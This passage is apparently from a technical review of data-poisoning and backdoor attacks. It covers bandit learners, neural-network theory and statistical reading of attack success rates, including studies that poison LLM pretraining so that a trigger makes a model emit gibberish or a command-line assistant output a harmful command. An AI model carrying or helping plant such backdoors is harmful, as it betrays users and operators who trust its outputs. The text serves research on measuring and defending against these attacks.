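The log already exists, so this probability is only over the learner's own random choices. UCB makes no random choices, so the attacker can make its next choice certain. With ε-greedy, the attacker can't influence exploration, so the smallest possible failure probability δ is ε_t·(K−1)/K. With K = 5 arms and ε_t = 1/t, this is about 0.08% after 1,000 rounds.

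They also attack Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible mean for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. A union bound over the rival arms turns the condition into a convex constraint that standard software can handle. In 1,000 simulated logs with five arms, the edits always met the condition, and their size relative to the original rewards was below 10% for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

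The last figure is doubtful. The paper's formula for Thompson sampling divides each arm's average by σ² before adding the random spread, but the standard formula does not. At the simulated noise level of 0.1, the division makes the gaps between arms 100 times larger relative to the spread, so the attacker needs a much smaller lead than against the standard algorithm.

Liu and Shroff also propose an online attack for an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm. The attacker estimates how far each rival arm is ahead of the target, adds the confidence bands for both arms, and subtracts the total from the rival's reward. They conclude that this works with probability at least 1−2δ against every learner whose regret is logarithmic with probability at least 1−δ. The argument has a gap, because that regret guarantee assumes fixed reward distributions, while the attacker's changes vary over time.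 A learner that tests for drift could satisfy the guarantee and still react differently to the attack.

### Rewards with a lowest and highest value

The attacks on the news site need impossible data. When the learner has shown B only once, 2β is about 6.2 minutes, so the attacker has to report a negative reading time for A. Larger changes to individual reading times would reduce the total change the attacker has to make. If he knows T and sets Δ₀ to about 11 minutes, the bound on that total falls from 495 to about 63. In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, Zuo (2020) reduced the total against UCB and Thompson sampling to roughly √(log T) without knowledge of T, and proved that it can't be much lower. But changes this large can require values such as minus eight minutes, which a site that records reading times would reject.

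Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, require every reward to stay between 0 and 1. Their attacker replaces each reward from a non-target arm with 0. Those arms then have a fixed distribution, so the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is best, and the gap in the previous argument disappears. Against a learner with logarithmic regret, the expected number of changes is of order

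(K−1) · log T / μ²

where μ is the target's mean reward. Rangi and colleagues also proved that UCB eventually tries every arm at least ln(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it sees, and that an attacker who spends less than order log T cannot cause regret proportional to T. Both results concern expected values, so they contain no δ.

A long run of zeros is easy to notice. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) considers a learner that tests its rewards for manipulation. The paper's attack succeeds only under certain conditions on the arms and on the first reward.

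Unpopular targets require large attacks because of the factor 1/μ². In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) found the best attack for such targets when the attacker can only add fake ratings before the learner starts, as a seller might by buying reviews. They count the attack as successful if, with probability at least 1−δ, UCB chooses the target in every later round. Their proof uses the same band and good event that Jun and colleagues used.

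Suppose the target's true mean is almost the lowest possible reward. To raise its average by ρ and keep it there while up to T genuine bad ratings come in, the attacker needs about Tρ/R fake top ratings, where R is the width of the rating scale. The attacker also needs about 9σ²·ln T/ρ² fake bottom ratings per rival to shrink each rival's UCB bonus below ρ. The total is smallest when two thirds of the fake ratings go to the target, and this minimum grows like T^(2/3) · (K·log T)^(1/3). With ten arms, a million rounds, σ = 0.5 and R = 1, it is about 124,000 fake ratings. If the target's mean is well above the lowest possible reward, on the order of K·log T fake ratings are enough.

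In an experiment with film ratings, the attack promoted a film that only 11 of 669 viewers had rated at least four stars. In every repetition, UCB recommended this film in every round after the attack. However, UCB started with only five genuine ratings per film and treated all the data it received as valid.

### Learners that allow for an attack

A defender can use the good event too. If an attacker changes an arm's rewards by at most C in total, he can shift its average over N pulls by at most C/N. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore widen the learner's confidence band by C/N and drop an arm only when it is clearly worse even after this correction. With C = 20 and 100 pulls, the extra width is 0.2. With probability at least 1−δ, the regret is at most of order

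Σ ln(KT/δ)/Δ + KC

where Δ is now an arm's distance from the best arm and the sum runs over the inferior arms.

No learner can avoid the term KC in general. The term applies to this learner even when nobody attacks, because the learner must try an arm about 2C/Δ times before dropping it. If the learner doesn't know C, the best bound of this type that Wang and colleagues obtain is about √(KT) + KC², which gives no useful guarantee once C reaches order √T.

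They also recall that an attacker can force regret proportional to T on any learner, using an amount of corruption of the same order as the learner's regret without an attack. An attack therefore needs little corruption when the learner has low regret on clean data.

Attackers can also manipulate learners designed for arbitrary reward sequences. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can make any such learner with vanishing average regret choose a target arm in all but a vanishing share of the T rounds, with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than T.

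A learner can defend itself if it can check some rewards at their source. Rangi and colleagues let it verify every reward while it explores, until it has identified the best arm with a failure probability of at most 1/T. It then chooses that arm for good and ignores all later rewards, so the attacker can no longer influence it. A wrong choice causes at most T regret and has probability at most 1/T, so it adds at most 1 to the expected regret. The learner needs an expected number of verifications of order log T/Δ² for each inferior arm, and its regret stays logarithmic however much the attacker alters the rewards.

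The same paper proves that when the learner can verify only B rewards and the attacker can corrupt rewards without limit, some reward distributions force a regret of order T·√(K/B). The two results are compatible because the first fixes the arms before the number of verifications, so the learner can keep verifying until it has told the arms apart. In the second, B is fixed first, and there are arms whose means differ by only about √(K/B). B verified rewards are too few to detect that difference, and a learner that chooses the wrong arm loses that much expected reward in every round.

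## Random initialisation in proofs about neural networks

Bandit learners choose each arm by a short formula, so a proof can follow them round by round. A neural network has thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start at random values. Gradient descent then changes them in many small steps that reduce the loss on the training data. To prove that an attack works, one can either show that it works on every model that fits the training data or follow the training from typical random initial weights.

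### Every model that fits the data

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, took the first approach. Their attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger that leaves the correct label unchanged, labels them as the other class and adds them to the training set. Suppose a bank scores applications by a weighted sum of 50 fields, and one field is zero in every genuine application, so its weight doesn't affect their scores. The attacker inserts applications that deserve a refusal, with a 1 in the unused field and the label "approve". A model that fits these applications must give that field enough weight to turn a refusal into an approval, so it then approves most future applicants who enter a 1 there.

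Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which the hypotheses can give any combination of labels while making no errors on clean data. If the hypotheses can memorise the triggered inputs, a backdoor attack exists. If the capacity for the allowed triggers is zero, such as for linear classifiers whose clean data fill a convex region, no attack exists. However, the definition of a successful attack requires some model to fit every clean and poisoned example, so zero capacity does not rule out a backdoor that slightly reduces accuracy on clean data.

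The existence result is a PAC argument in which the attacker does the teaching. Take a hypothesis that gives the attacker's label to less than a share 1−ε of triggered inputs. It fits m random poisoned examples with probability at most (1−ε)^m. By the union bound, the chance that any of N such hypotheses fits them all is at most

N · (1−ε)^m

which is below 1% for N = 1,000, ε = 5% and m = 225. With probability at least 99% over the draw of the poisoned examples, every hypothesis that fits them therefore gives the attacker's label to at least 95% of triggered inputs. The number of clean examples doesn't matter. For infinite classes, the required m is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the VC dimension.

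The theorem does not involve a random seed, but it covers every hypothesis with zero training error. One fixed poison set therefore works for every seed from which training reaches zero error.

The number of poisoned pictures the theorem requires grows with the VC dimension. A network that can fit every two-way labelling of its 50,000 training pictures has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so for ε = 5% the theorem requires on the order of a million poisoned pictures. Such a network could memorise a few hundred poisoned pictures one by one and ignore the trigger everywhere else. Whether it does depends on which model training finds among those that fit the data, and the capacity argument can't establish that.

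### Random triggers and random keys

The attacker can also supply some of the randomness. Suppose the clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, and a linear classifier separates them with margin γ, the smallest distance from a clean input to the boundary. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction works as a trigger if d is at least of order s·ln(s/δ)/γ². With s = 10 and d = 10,000, a random vector's projection onto the clean data's subspace has only about 3% of the vector's length, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the data are. The failure probability δ covers the choice of trigger as well as the draws of clean and poisoned examples.

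*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) considers data owners who poison their own pictures to stop others from training on them. Authorised users receive a secret key that lets them detect the poison. The key has one number for each of the d values in a picture, and the detector takes the inner product of the key and the picture.

If the key consists of random plus and minus ones, its products with the values of a clean picture largely cancel, leaving a total of order √d. The watermark moves q of the values by ε_w each, in the direction of the key's signs, and so adds q·ε_w to the total. This addition stands out from the clean total once q is well above √d/ε_w. If the owner keeps the poison out of the watermarked positions, the total can be taken over those positions alone. The clean total is then of order √q, and a q of order 1/ε_w² is enough.

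For a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture and changes of at most 8/255 of the full range, their formulas require about 37,500 watermarked values in the first case and 9,400 in the second, out of 150,528. A watermarked picture then scores higher than a clean one with probability at least 98% over the pictures and the key. These theorems concern detection and involve no trained network. Zhu and colleagues also bound how much the watermark can weaken the poison, but they assume that the original attack succeeds.

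### Averages over many neurons

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of m neurons and gives the output

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. If all neurons started with the same weights, they would receive the same update at every step and the network would act like a single neuron forever. Random starting weights prevent this.

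Random initialisation also makes a wide network predictable, because many quantities at the start of training are averages over independent neurons. The good event in such a proof is that all these averages are close to their means, and the rest of the argument is deterministic, as in the bandit proofs.

The most important such quantity is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. Write θ for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values. For small changes,

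f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where the gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. The kernel of two inputs is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

and it measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x.

If only the outgoing weights aⱼ are trained, K(x, x′) is the average over neurons of max(0, wⱼ·x) · max(0, wⱼ·x′). For x = x′ of length 1 and standard normal weights, each term has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.12, so the kernel value is typically within about 0.11 of 0.5 with 100 neurons, and within about 0.011 with 10,000. If the incoming weights are trained too, K also includes a second average of the same kind. In a wide network, each weight moves very little because the change in output is spread across all of them, so the kernel barely changes during training. With this scaling, the linear approximation becomes exact at infinite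 width.

### One set of flipped labels, many starts

For squared loss and training until the network fits every label, the linear approximation gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ cᵢ(x) · ( yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ) )

where f₀ is the network's output before training. The coefficients cᵢ(x) come from the kernel and depend on the training inputs but not on their labels.

In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is deterministic, but f₀ remains random unless the developer scales it down, so predictions still vary between seeds. Changing only the labels shifts the output on x by the same amount for every seed, because the shift is the sum of cᵢ(x) times the change in yᵢ. One fixed poison set can therefore work for most seeds. For example, suppose a positive output means "approve" and the target applicant's output averages −0.25 over seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the flipped labels add 0.5, the average becomes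 +0.25 and the applicant is approved for about 99.4% of seeds.

The formula also gives an exact certificate of how many label flips are needed to change a prediction. Suppose f₀ = 0, the labels are ±1, the output on x is 0.25, and the three largest terms cᵢ(x)·yᵢ are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03. Flipping a label subtracts twice its term from the output. Two flips can therefore lower the output no further than 0.05, so they cannot change the prediction, but flipping all three of these labels lowers it to −0.01 and does change it.

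For a finite network this is only an approximation. The guarantee for two flips carries over if the network's output stays within 0.05 of the kernel's for every such relabelling. Without such a bound, the certificate could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) computed exact kernel-based certificates against label poisoning for graph neural networks, which learn from linked data. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, note that these certificates are exact for the network only in the infinite-width limit. Their own certificate avoids the approximation, but it covers only one fixed initialisation and data order.

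Poisoned inputs are harder to handle than flipped labels. Relabelling leaves the kernel unchanged, so one good event covers all possible flips. But an attacker who chooses inputs after seeing the starting weights can look for ones whose kernel values are far from average. In the example with 10,000 neurons, the typical error for a fixed input was 0.011. The largest error over all inputs of length 1 is of order √(d/m), where d is the number of input values and m is the number of neurons. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, this is about 0.55. The network therefore needs many more neurons than input values for the kernel to be reliable against this attacker.

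### A finite network that needs no random start

Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar (2020), in *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack*, prove a limit on the attacker without requiring a wide network. All neurons in their network share one filter, a single list of weights w, so there is no symmetry to break and training can start from any value of w. The network predicts a number, and a network with the same structure and filter w* generates the true labels. For each sampled input, the attacker tosses a biased coin to decide whether to attack and, if so, can shift the label by up to θ.

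A special training rule, which resembles gradient descent but isn't the same, ends within a distance

ε = θ / √( c·δ )

of w* with probability at least 1−δ over the sampled inputs and the attacker's coins. The constant c depends on the inputs and on how often the attacker acts, and the theorem needs it to be positive. For a single neuron with 100 standard normal inputs and an attack on 1% of the labels, c is about 9. The distance is then about 1.5θ for δ = 5%, but 15θ for δ = 0.05%. Extra confidence is much more expensive than in the bandit theorems.

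The attacker may change every label by up to θ if c is positive for the inputs, but can't replace the inputs themselves. The theorem therefore doesn't cover backdoor attacks that insert inputs containing a trigger.

### When the features move

In the kernel limit, the features that neurons detect stay fixed at their random initialisation. Finite networks can turn their neurons towards useful patterns, and a trigger is useful for fitting poisoned data. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies this effect in an exactly solvable model. Two classes form overlapping Gaussian clouds. The attacker shifts a share π of one class by a trigger of strength α and relabels those points. The learner is either a linear classifier or the same classifier plus one quadratic neuron pointing along the trigger.

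In the linear classifier, the poison shifts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger moves an input by α in that direction, so the output shifts by about πα². The quadratic neuron gains curvature proportional to πα² and responds to the square of α, so its output shifts by an amount of order πα⁴. To keep the attack equally effective with less poison, the attacker has to raise α in proportion to π^(−1/2) for the linear classifier, but only π^(−1/4) for the quadratic neuron.

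The table gives the trigger strength, in standard deviations of the noise, needed for a 90% attack success rate. The values come from their formulas for small π, applied to classes that a clean classifier separates with 93% accuracy.

| Poisoned share of the class | Linear classifier | With quadratic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

Seddik and Seddik conclude that audits based on frozen features can seriously underestimate an attacker. They argue that a neuron frozen in a random direction hardly overlaps with the trigger, because with d inputs the squared overlap averages 1/d of its maximum. This is right for one neuron, but a wide network has many, and d(d+1)/2 frozen quadratic neurons in random directions can together reproduce any quadratic detector, including the one for the trigger. For a CIFAR-10 image that is about 4.7 million neurons,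 and the learner needs enough data to fit them. Comparing a linear model with a quadratic one therefore doesn't establish the same gap for kernels of wide networks.

Their experiments are consistent with this. On synthetic data and three image collections, a network that learned its features needed a weaker trigger at every poison share than the same network with frozen features. The theorems assume unlimited data and place the neuron along the trigger from the start, so they don't involve a random seed.

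*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) proves that in regularised linear models with squared loss, the model's alignment with the trigger peaks at a finite trigger strength. This alignment governs attack success, so strengthening the trigger past that point makes the attack less effective. The paper reports the same behaviour in ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network.

### A race between the trigger and the real features

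Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, follow training from random initialisation until the backdoor works. Each of their n images has P patches of d numbers. One patch contains one of K features, whose sign gives the label, and the others contain noise. In n_p images of one class, the attacker replaces a noise patch with a trigger v and changes the label. The network has C channels, each applying one filter to every patch, and the filters start as small Gaussian vectors with scale σ₀.

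Let g be the component of a filter along the trigger. A channel's response to a patch is cubic near zero, so its slope there is proportional to g², and early in training g grows roughly as

g′ = r·g², with r = n_p·‖v‖² / (2n)

where ‖v‖ is the trigger's length. The solution reaches a size of order 1 after a time of about 1/(r·g₀), so a filter that starts with twice the component learns the trigger in half the time. If g starts at zero, it stays there. If it starts with the wrong sign, it only creeps back towards zero.

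A backdoor therefore needs at least one filter that starts with a reasonably large component in the right direction. A given filter has an initial component of at least half of σ₀‖v‖ in that direction with probability 31%. The chance that none of 14 filters has one is about 0.6%, and with 28 filters it falls to 0.003%. Li and Liu's initialisation lemma also bounds the largest component above by √(ln d) times σ₀‖v‖. The bound should be √(2·ln d) times σ₀‖v‖ for the failure probability they state, but this does not affect the theorem, which ignores constants and logarithms.

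The features grow by the same equation. Each appears in about n/K images and the trigger in n_p, so a strong trigger can grow faster than the features even when poisoned images are rare. The theorem requires n_p·‖v‖² to be much larger than n/K. With 10,000 images, 100 features of length 1 and 100 poisoned images, the trigger must be much longer than 1. The trained network then classifies nearly all clean inputs correctly and gives nearly all triggered inputs the attacker's label, whereas a network trained on clean data gives few triggered inputs that label.

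Li and Liu don't say what the theorem's probability covers. In their set-up, the clean images, the choice of images to poison and the starting weights are random. The order of the data adds no randomness, because each step uses the whole training set. The attacker doesn't see the starting weights, so a small joint failure probability also implies a result for fixed poison sets. If the attack fails for at most 1% of all combinations of poisoned data set and starting weights, then at least 90% of the poisoned data sets must work from at least 90% of starting weights, by the same arithmetic as for average success rates. Li and Liu don't state this consequence, and their bound leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no percentage for any particular network.

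### How close the assumptions come to real training

The number of channels in Li and Liu's theorem only has to grow like ln d, where d is the number of values in each patch, so their network is far from the infinite-width limit. However, n·P²·K must be much smaller than √d. With 1,000 images (n), ten patches (P) and ten features (K), each patch would need far more than a trillion values. The theorem also assumes that the trigger is perpendicular to every feature and that only the first layer is trained.

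Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, only partly match the theorem. For a fixed trigger and number of features, the theorem's condition concerns the share of poisoned images. In the experiments, 160 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 95% in training sets of both 4,000 and 8,000 images, although the share was half as large in the larger set.

In *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, Wang and Arora (2025) extend this kind of analysis to a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They prove that a backdoor succeeds if the trigger is strong but not overly dominant. Their transformer has a single attention head, while language models have many heads in many layers.

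Developers usually train all layers of a deep network on small batches in random order. Manoj and Blum's theorem still applies to such a network for every seed that reaches zero training error, but it typically requires a poison budget larger than the data set. None of the other theorems gives a lower bound on the share of seeds for which a small, fixed poison set works, so estimating that share requires training the network repeatedly with different seeds.

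## Experiments: success rates over seeds, targets and outputs

To estimate how often a fixed poison set works, an experimenter builds the poisoned training set once, trains the victim model on it from several fresh seeds, and counts the models that produce the bad event. If the seeds are independent, the runs are independent trials with the same chance of success, which is the success probability of that poison set on that target.

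The experimenter can also build new poison for every run. The success count then also depends on how well each search for poison went, so it measures the attack method instead of one poison set. In both designs, the test seeds must not have been used to choose the poison. Suppose an attacker makes ten poison sets that each work for 37% of seeds, tests each on three seeds, and reports only the best result. The probability that at least one set succeeds on all three seeds is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single set.

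The count also needs a comparison with clean training. Some test inputs are so ambiguous that a model trained on clean data often gives them the attacker's label, and the poison doesn't cause those successes.

### What a few runs can prove

If an attack succeeds in three runs out of three, the observed rate is 100%. But an attack that works for only half of all seeds would do the same one time in eight. An exact binomial bound makes this reasoning precise. For k successes in n runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p that solves

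Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1−p)^(n−j) = 0.05, summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. The left side is the probability of at least k successes when each run succeeds with probability p. With any smaller p, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. If every run succeeds, only the term pⁿ remains, and the bound is 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs | Lower bound if all succeed | Lower bound if one fails |
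|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 8 | 69% | 53% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

Claiming a success probability of at least 95% therefore takes 59 straight successes, or 93 runs if one of them fails. Claiming at least 99% takes 299 straight successes.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. If none of three runs succeeds, the success probability could still be as high as 63%.

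The 95% confidence level is separate from the success probability. It means that, over many experiments, the method gives a bound above the true success probability at most 5% of the time. (Defenders who estimate a model's behaviour by random sampling have to allow for the same kind of error.)

### 900 attacks on pictures of planes

In the September 2026 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues attacked the first 100 test pictures of planes in CIFAR-10. They tried to get each picture classified as each of the nine other classes, 900 attacks in total, and ran every attack eight times with a budget of 1%. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight runs and 17.44% succeeded in at most three.

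With only eight runs per attack, some of this spread could be due to chance. If every attack had the same success probability of 78.94%, about 15% of them would succeed in all eight runs, and about 1.3% would succeed in at most three. The actual shares are roughly four and thirteen times as large, so the attacks must differ in difficulty.

The 528 attacks with a perfect score are not necessarily close to certain. An attack with a success probability of 90% gets eight out of eight 43% of the time. If a share s of the attacks have a success probability above 90%, the expected share of perfect scores is at most

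s + 0.43 · (1 − s)

and this reaches 58.67% only if s is at least about 27%, ignoring the sampling error in the 58.67% itself. For a success probability of 95%, the same calculation gives no lower limit at all, because attacks with exactly that probability would get a perfect score 66% of the time. One more run of each of the 528 attacks with a fresh seed would give a fair estimate of their average success probability, though not of each one separately.

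Xu and colleagues used eight random initialisations for each attack. They don't state in the main text whether all eight networks trained on the same poison set, so it is unclear whether the success rates are for fixed poison sets or for the attack method as a whole.

The success rate also depends on the class that the attacker wants. In a larger experiment on 100 selected pictures per class, attacks on pictures of birds succeeded 60% of the time for the hardest target class and 84% for the easiest. A single success rate for pictures of birds therefore averages over target classes as well as over pictures and seeds.

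### The case for testing on the hardest targets

Xu and colleagues want experimenters to judge attacks on the hardest targets, and they propose a way to find these targets without running any attack. They train 100 networks on clean data and check after each of 40 passes through the data whether each network classifies a given picture correctly. The average of these 4,000 results measures how reliably clean networks classify the picture.

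The larger experiment used the 50 most reliably and the 50 least reliably classified pictures of each class, with 72,000 attack runs in total. For planes, the attack succeeded in 47.28% of runs on the most reliably classified pictures and in 93.83% of runs on the least reliably classified ones.

Selecting the pictures by clean training keeps the test fair. If an experimenter instead picked the pictures with the worst results in a first round of attacks and reported those same results, the reported success rate would be too low, because the attacker would have just been unlucky on some of those pictures.

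A network's confidence at the end of training cannot replace its average confidence during training as a predictor of attack success. Xu and colleagues tested an attack meant to get planes classified as birds on two groups of planes, one classified more reliably than the other. Networks trained on clean data ended with more than 99% confidence in the correct class for both groups, but the attack succeeded in 47% of runs on the more reliable group and 91% on the less reliable one.

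With a poison budget of 1%, the attack worked on nearly all pictures of dogs, and the difference between hard and easy targets appeared only at smaller budgets.

| Poisoning budget | Success rate, reliably classified dogs | Success rate, unreliably classified dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

The ranking failed for one attack on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training pictures for each. The attack succeeded in 66% of runs on the most reliably classified pictures, 84% on the middle group and 25% on the pictures ranked easiest to attack. Xu and colleagues think the networks had too little data per class for their training history to be informative.

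The high success rates on easy targets may also partly reflect errors that clean models already make. One picture of a car was so unusual that clean networks classified it correctly only 2.75% of the time, and the attacks on it succeeded in 98.61% of runs. Xu and colleagues found that a clean model already predicted the attacker's class for 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of picture and target class, and they removed these before comparing target classes. If the 93.83% average for planes includes any of these combinations, it overstates the poison's effect.

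A claim that an attack works on any given target has to hold for the hardest targets. But an attacker who can choose the target needs only one easy one, so a low success rate on hard targets gives a developer little reassurance. Xu and colleagues therefore advise defenders to start by protecting the easiest targets, which are the least reliably classified inputs.

### Three seeds per language model

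Training a language model takes far more compute than training a small image classifier, so experimenters usually train few models and test each one on many prompts. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the largest pretraining poisoning experiment up to then. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used eight combinations of model size and amount of clean data, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and trained each of the resulting 24 configurations with three seeds.

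The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by the output's perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each next word fragment at random from 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, averaged over 300 test prompts. All models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents passed this threshold, with increases above 200 by the end of training. They observed no successful attack with 100 documents.

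Three successes in three runs show, with 95% confidence, only that a configuration's success probability is at least 37%. Pooling the eight combinations of size and data gives a stronger bound. All 24 runs with 250 documents succeeded, so at the same confidence level the average success probability across the combinations is at least 0.05^(1/24), or 88%. This holds even if the combinations differ, because the product of n probabilities is never larger than their average raised to the nth power. One of the eight could still have a success probability well below 88%. Similarly, all 24 runs with 100 documents failed, so the average success probability with 100 documents is at most 12%.

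Any threshold between 50 and 200 would have given the same counts. However, an average over prompts doesn't show how many prompts set off the backdoor. If a quarter of them raised the perplexity by 400 and the rest had no effect, the average increase would be 100, and the attack would count as successful.

The success rate can also depend on how long after the poisoning the experimenter measures it. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The backdoor's success rate was close to 100% right after the poisoned training steps and fell slowly as they continued training the model on clean data.

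### Counting one success in 32 outputs

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor from pretraining can make a command-line assistant output a harmful command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained them further on clean data in several stages. They used three seeds for each size. They tested each finished model on about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, drew 32 outputs per prompt, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one output contained the command.

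For the largest model and the more effective of two triggers, the success rate by this measure was 92.7%, averaged over the seeds. This does not mean that 92.7% of outputs contained the command. If each output for a prompt contains it independently with probability p, the prompt counts as a success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^32

which is already 28% for p = 1%, 81% for p = 5% and 97% for p = 10%.

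Setting this expression equal to 92.7% gives p = 7.9%. Prompts differ in p, but the average single-output rate can't be lower than this, because the expression rises ever more slowly as p grows. For a given average of p, the success rate is therefore highest when p is the same for all prompts. The average could be as high as 92.7%, if that share of prompts produced the command every time and the rest never did, and the headline figure is consistent with any rate in between.

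Hu and colleagues give the actual rate, 50.9%, in an appendix. The rate varied widely between prompts. If every prompt had p = 50.9%, practically all of them would produce the command at least once in 32 outputs, but 7.3% never did.

Hu and colleagues justify their measure by pointing out that a deployed assistant encounters the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Their measure is reasonable for estimating the chance that a backdoor ever works, but the single-output rate is the right one for the chance that it works on a particular request.

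After the clean training stages, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of single outputs on prompts without the trigger. For up to 1.0% of these prompts, at least one of 32 outputs contained the command. This 1.0% is the figure to compare with 92.7%, because both use the one-in-32 measure.

### Many outputs, few training runs

Across the three seeds, the largest model's single-output rate ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%, and its one-in-32 rate from 87.9% to 96.7%. The choice of prompts adds much less uncertainty. With about 1,000 prompts, it gives a one-in-32 rate near 93% a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Hu and colleagues drew more than 95,000 outputs for this result, but from only three trained models, so drawing more outputs from those models would do little to predict the rates for a fourth seed.

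More training runs would support a stronger guarantee, but they take a lot of compute. Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 GPUs, or 72 GPU-days. Pretraining 59 models, the minimum needed to claim a 95% success rate, would take almost 12 GPU-years.

Hu and colleagues therefore used a single seed to test smaller budgets with the less effective trigger. The one-in-32 rate fell from 20.0% with 0.1% poison to 0.8% with 0.01%, but was 1.4% with only 0.0005%. They attribute this small rise to the noise of single runs. The starting value is just as uncertain, because the three main runs with 0.1% poison gave 20.0%, 3.8% and about 7.7%, and this comparison used the seed with the highest rate. The first cut in the budget reduced the rate 25-fold from that seed's value, but the reduction would be about fivefold from the lowest of the three.

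Similarly, one 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached a rate of 20.8%, while three models of the same size, trained on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as many poisoned documents, reached at most 9.4%. The amount of clean data may explain part of the difference, but a single run can't separate its effect from that of the seed.

### Does a larger model make the attack easier?

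Souly and colleagues found that the same number of documents was enough at every model size, and that attack success stayed roughly constant. Hu and colleagues, however, found that success rose steeply with size. The table shows their results for the more effective trigger after all stages of training, with the range over three seeds in brackets.

| Parameters | At least one success in 32 outputs | Single outputs |
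|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

The averages rise with model size, but the best of the smallest models did better than the worst of the middle ones. All three of the largest models did better than all three of the middle ones. If size made no difference, this would still happen by chance one time in 20, and ranking three runs against three others can't give stronger evidence than that.

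The measured effect of model size depends on how success is scored. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters multiplied the one-in-32 rate by 1.8 and the single-output rate by 4.7. The one-in-32 rate can't rise above 100%, so it greatly understates the improvement when most prompts already succeed at least once.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments scaled clean data differently. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean data, about 20 tokens per parameter, while keeping the number of poisoned documents the same. Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document and more clean data weakens the attack, the two effects could roughly cancel in Souly and colleagues' experiment, leaving only the effect of model size in Hu and colleagues'. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

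The measures can't be compared numerically either, because a rise in perplexity can't be converted into a rate of harmful commands. Souly and colleagues also measured gibberish during pretraining, whereas the command in the other experiment had to survive several more stages of clean training. In five further runs, Hu and colleagues used only 250 poisoned documents, with a different combination of model size and trigger each time, and none of the five models ever produced the command. Each model had about 32,000 chances to do so, which makes this strong evidence about those five models. It is weak evidence about new seeds, because five failures in five runs are still consistent with an average success probability of up to 45%.

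### One run in each condition

When training is expensive, researchers often prefer to try many conditions once instead of repeating a few. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned fine-tuning data can make a language model favour a chosen person, country or religion. They asked each trained model 50 versions of a question about its favourite in some category and counted the answers that named the target.

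Success rates varied widely. Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan in 96% of its answers after one poisoning and Catholicism in 12% after another. For Gemma-4-12B, the rates were 6% for Reagan and 38% for Catholicism. When trained on clean data, neither model ever named Reagan or Catholicism.

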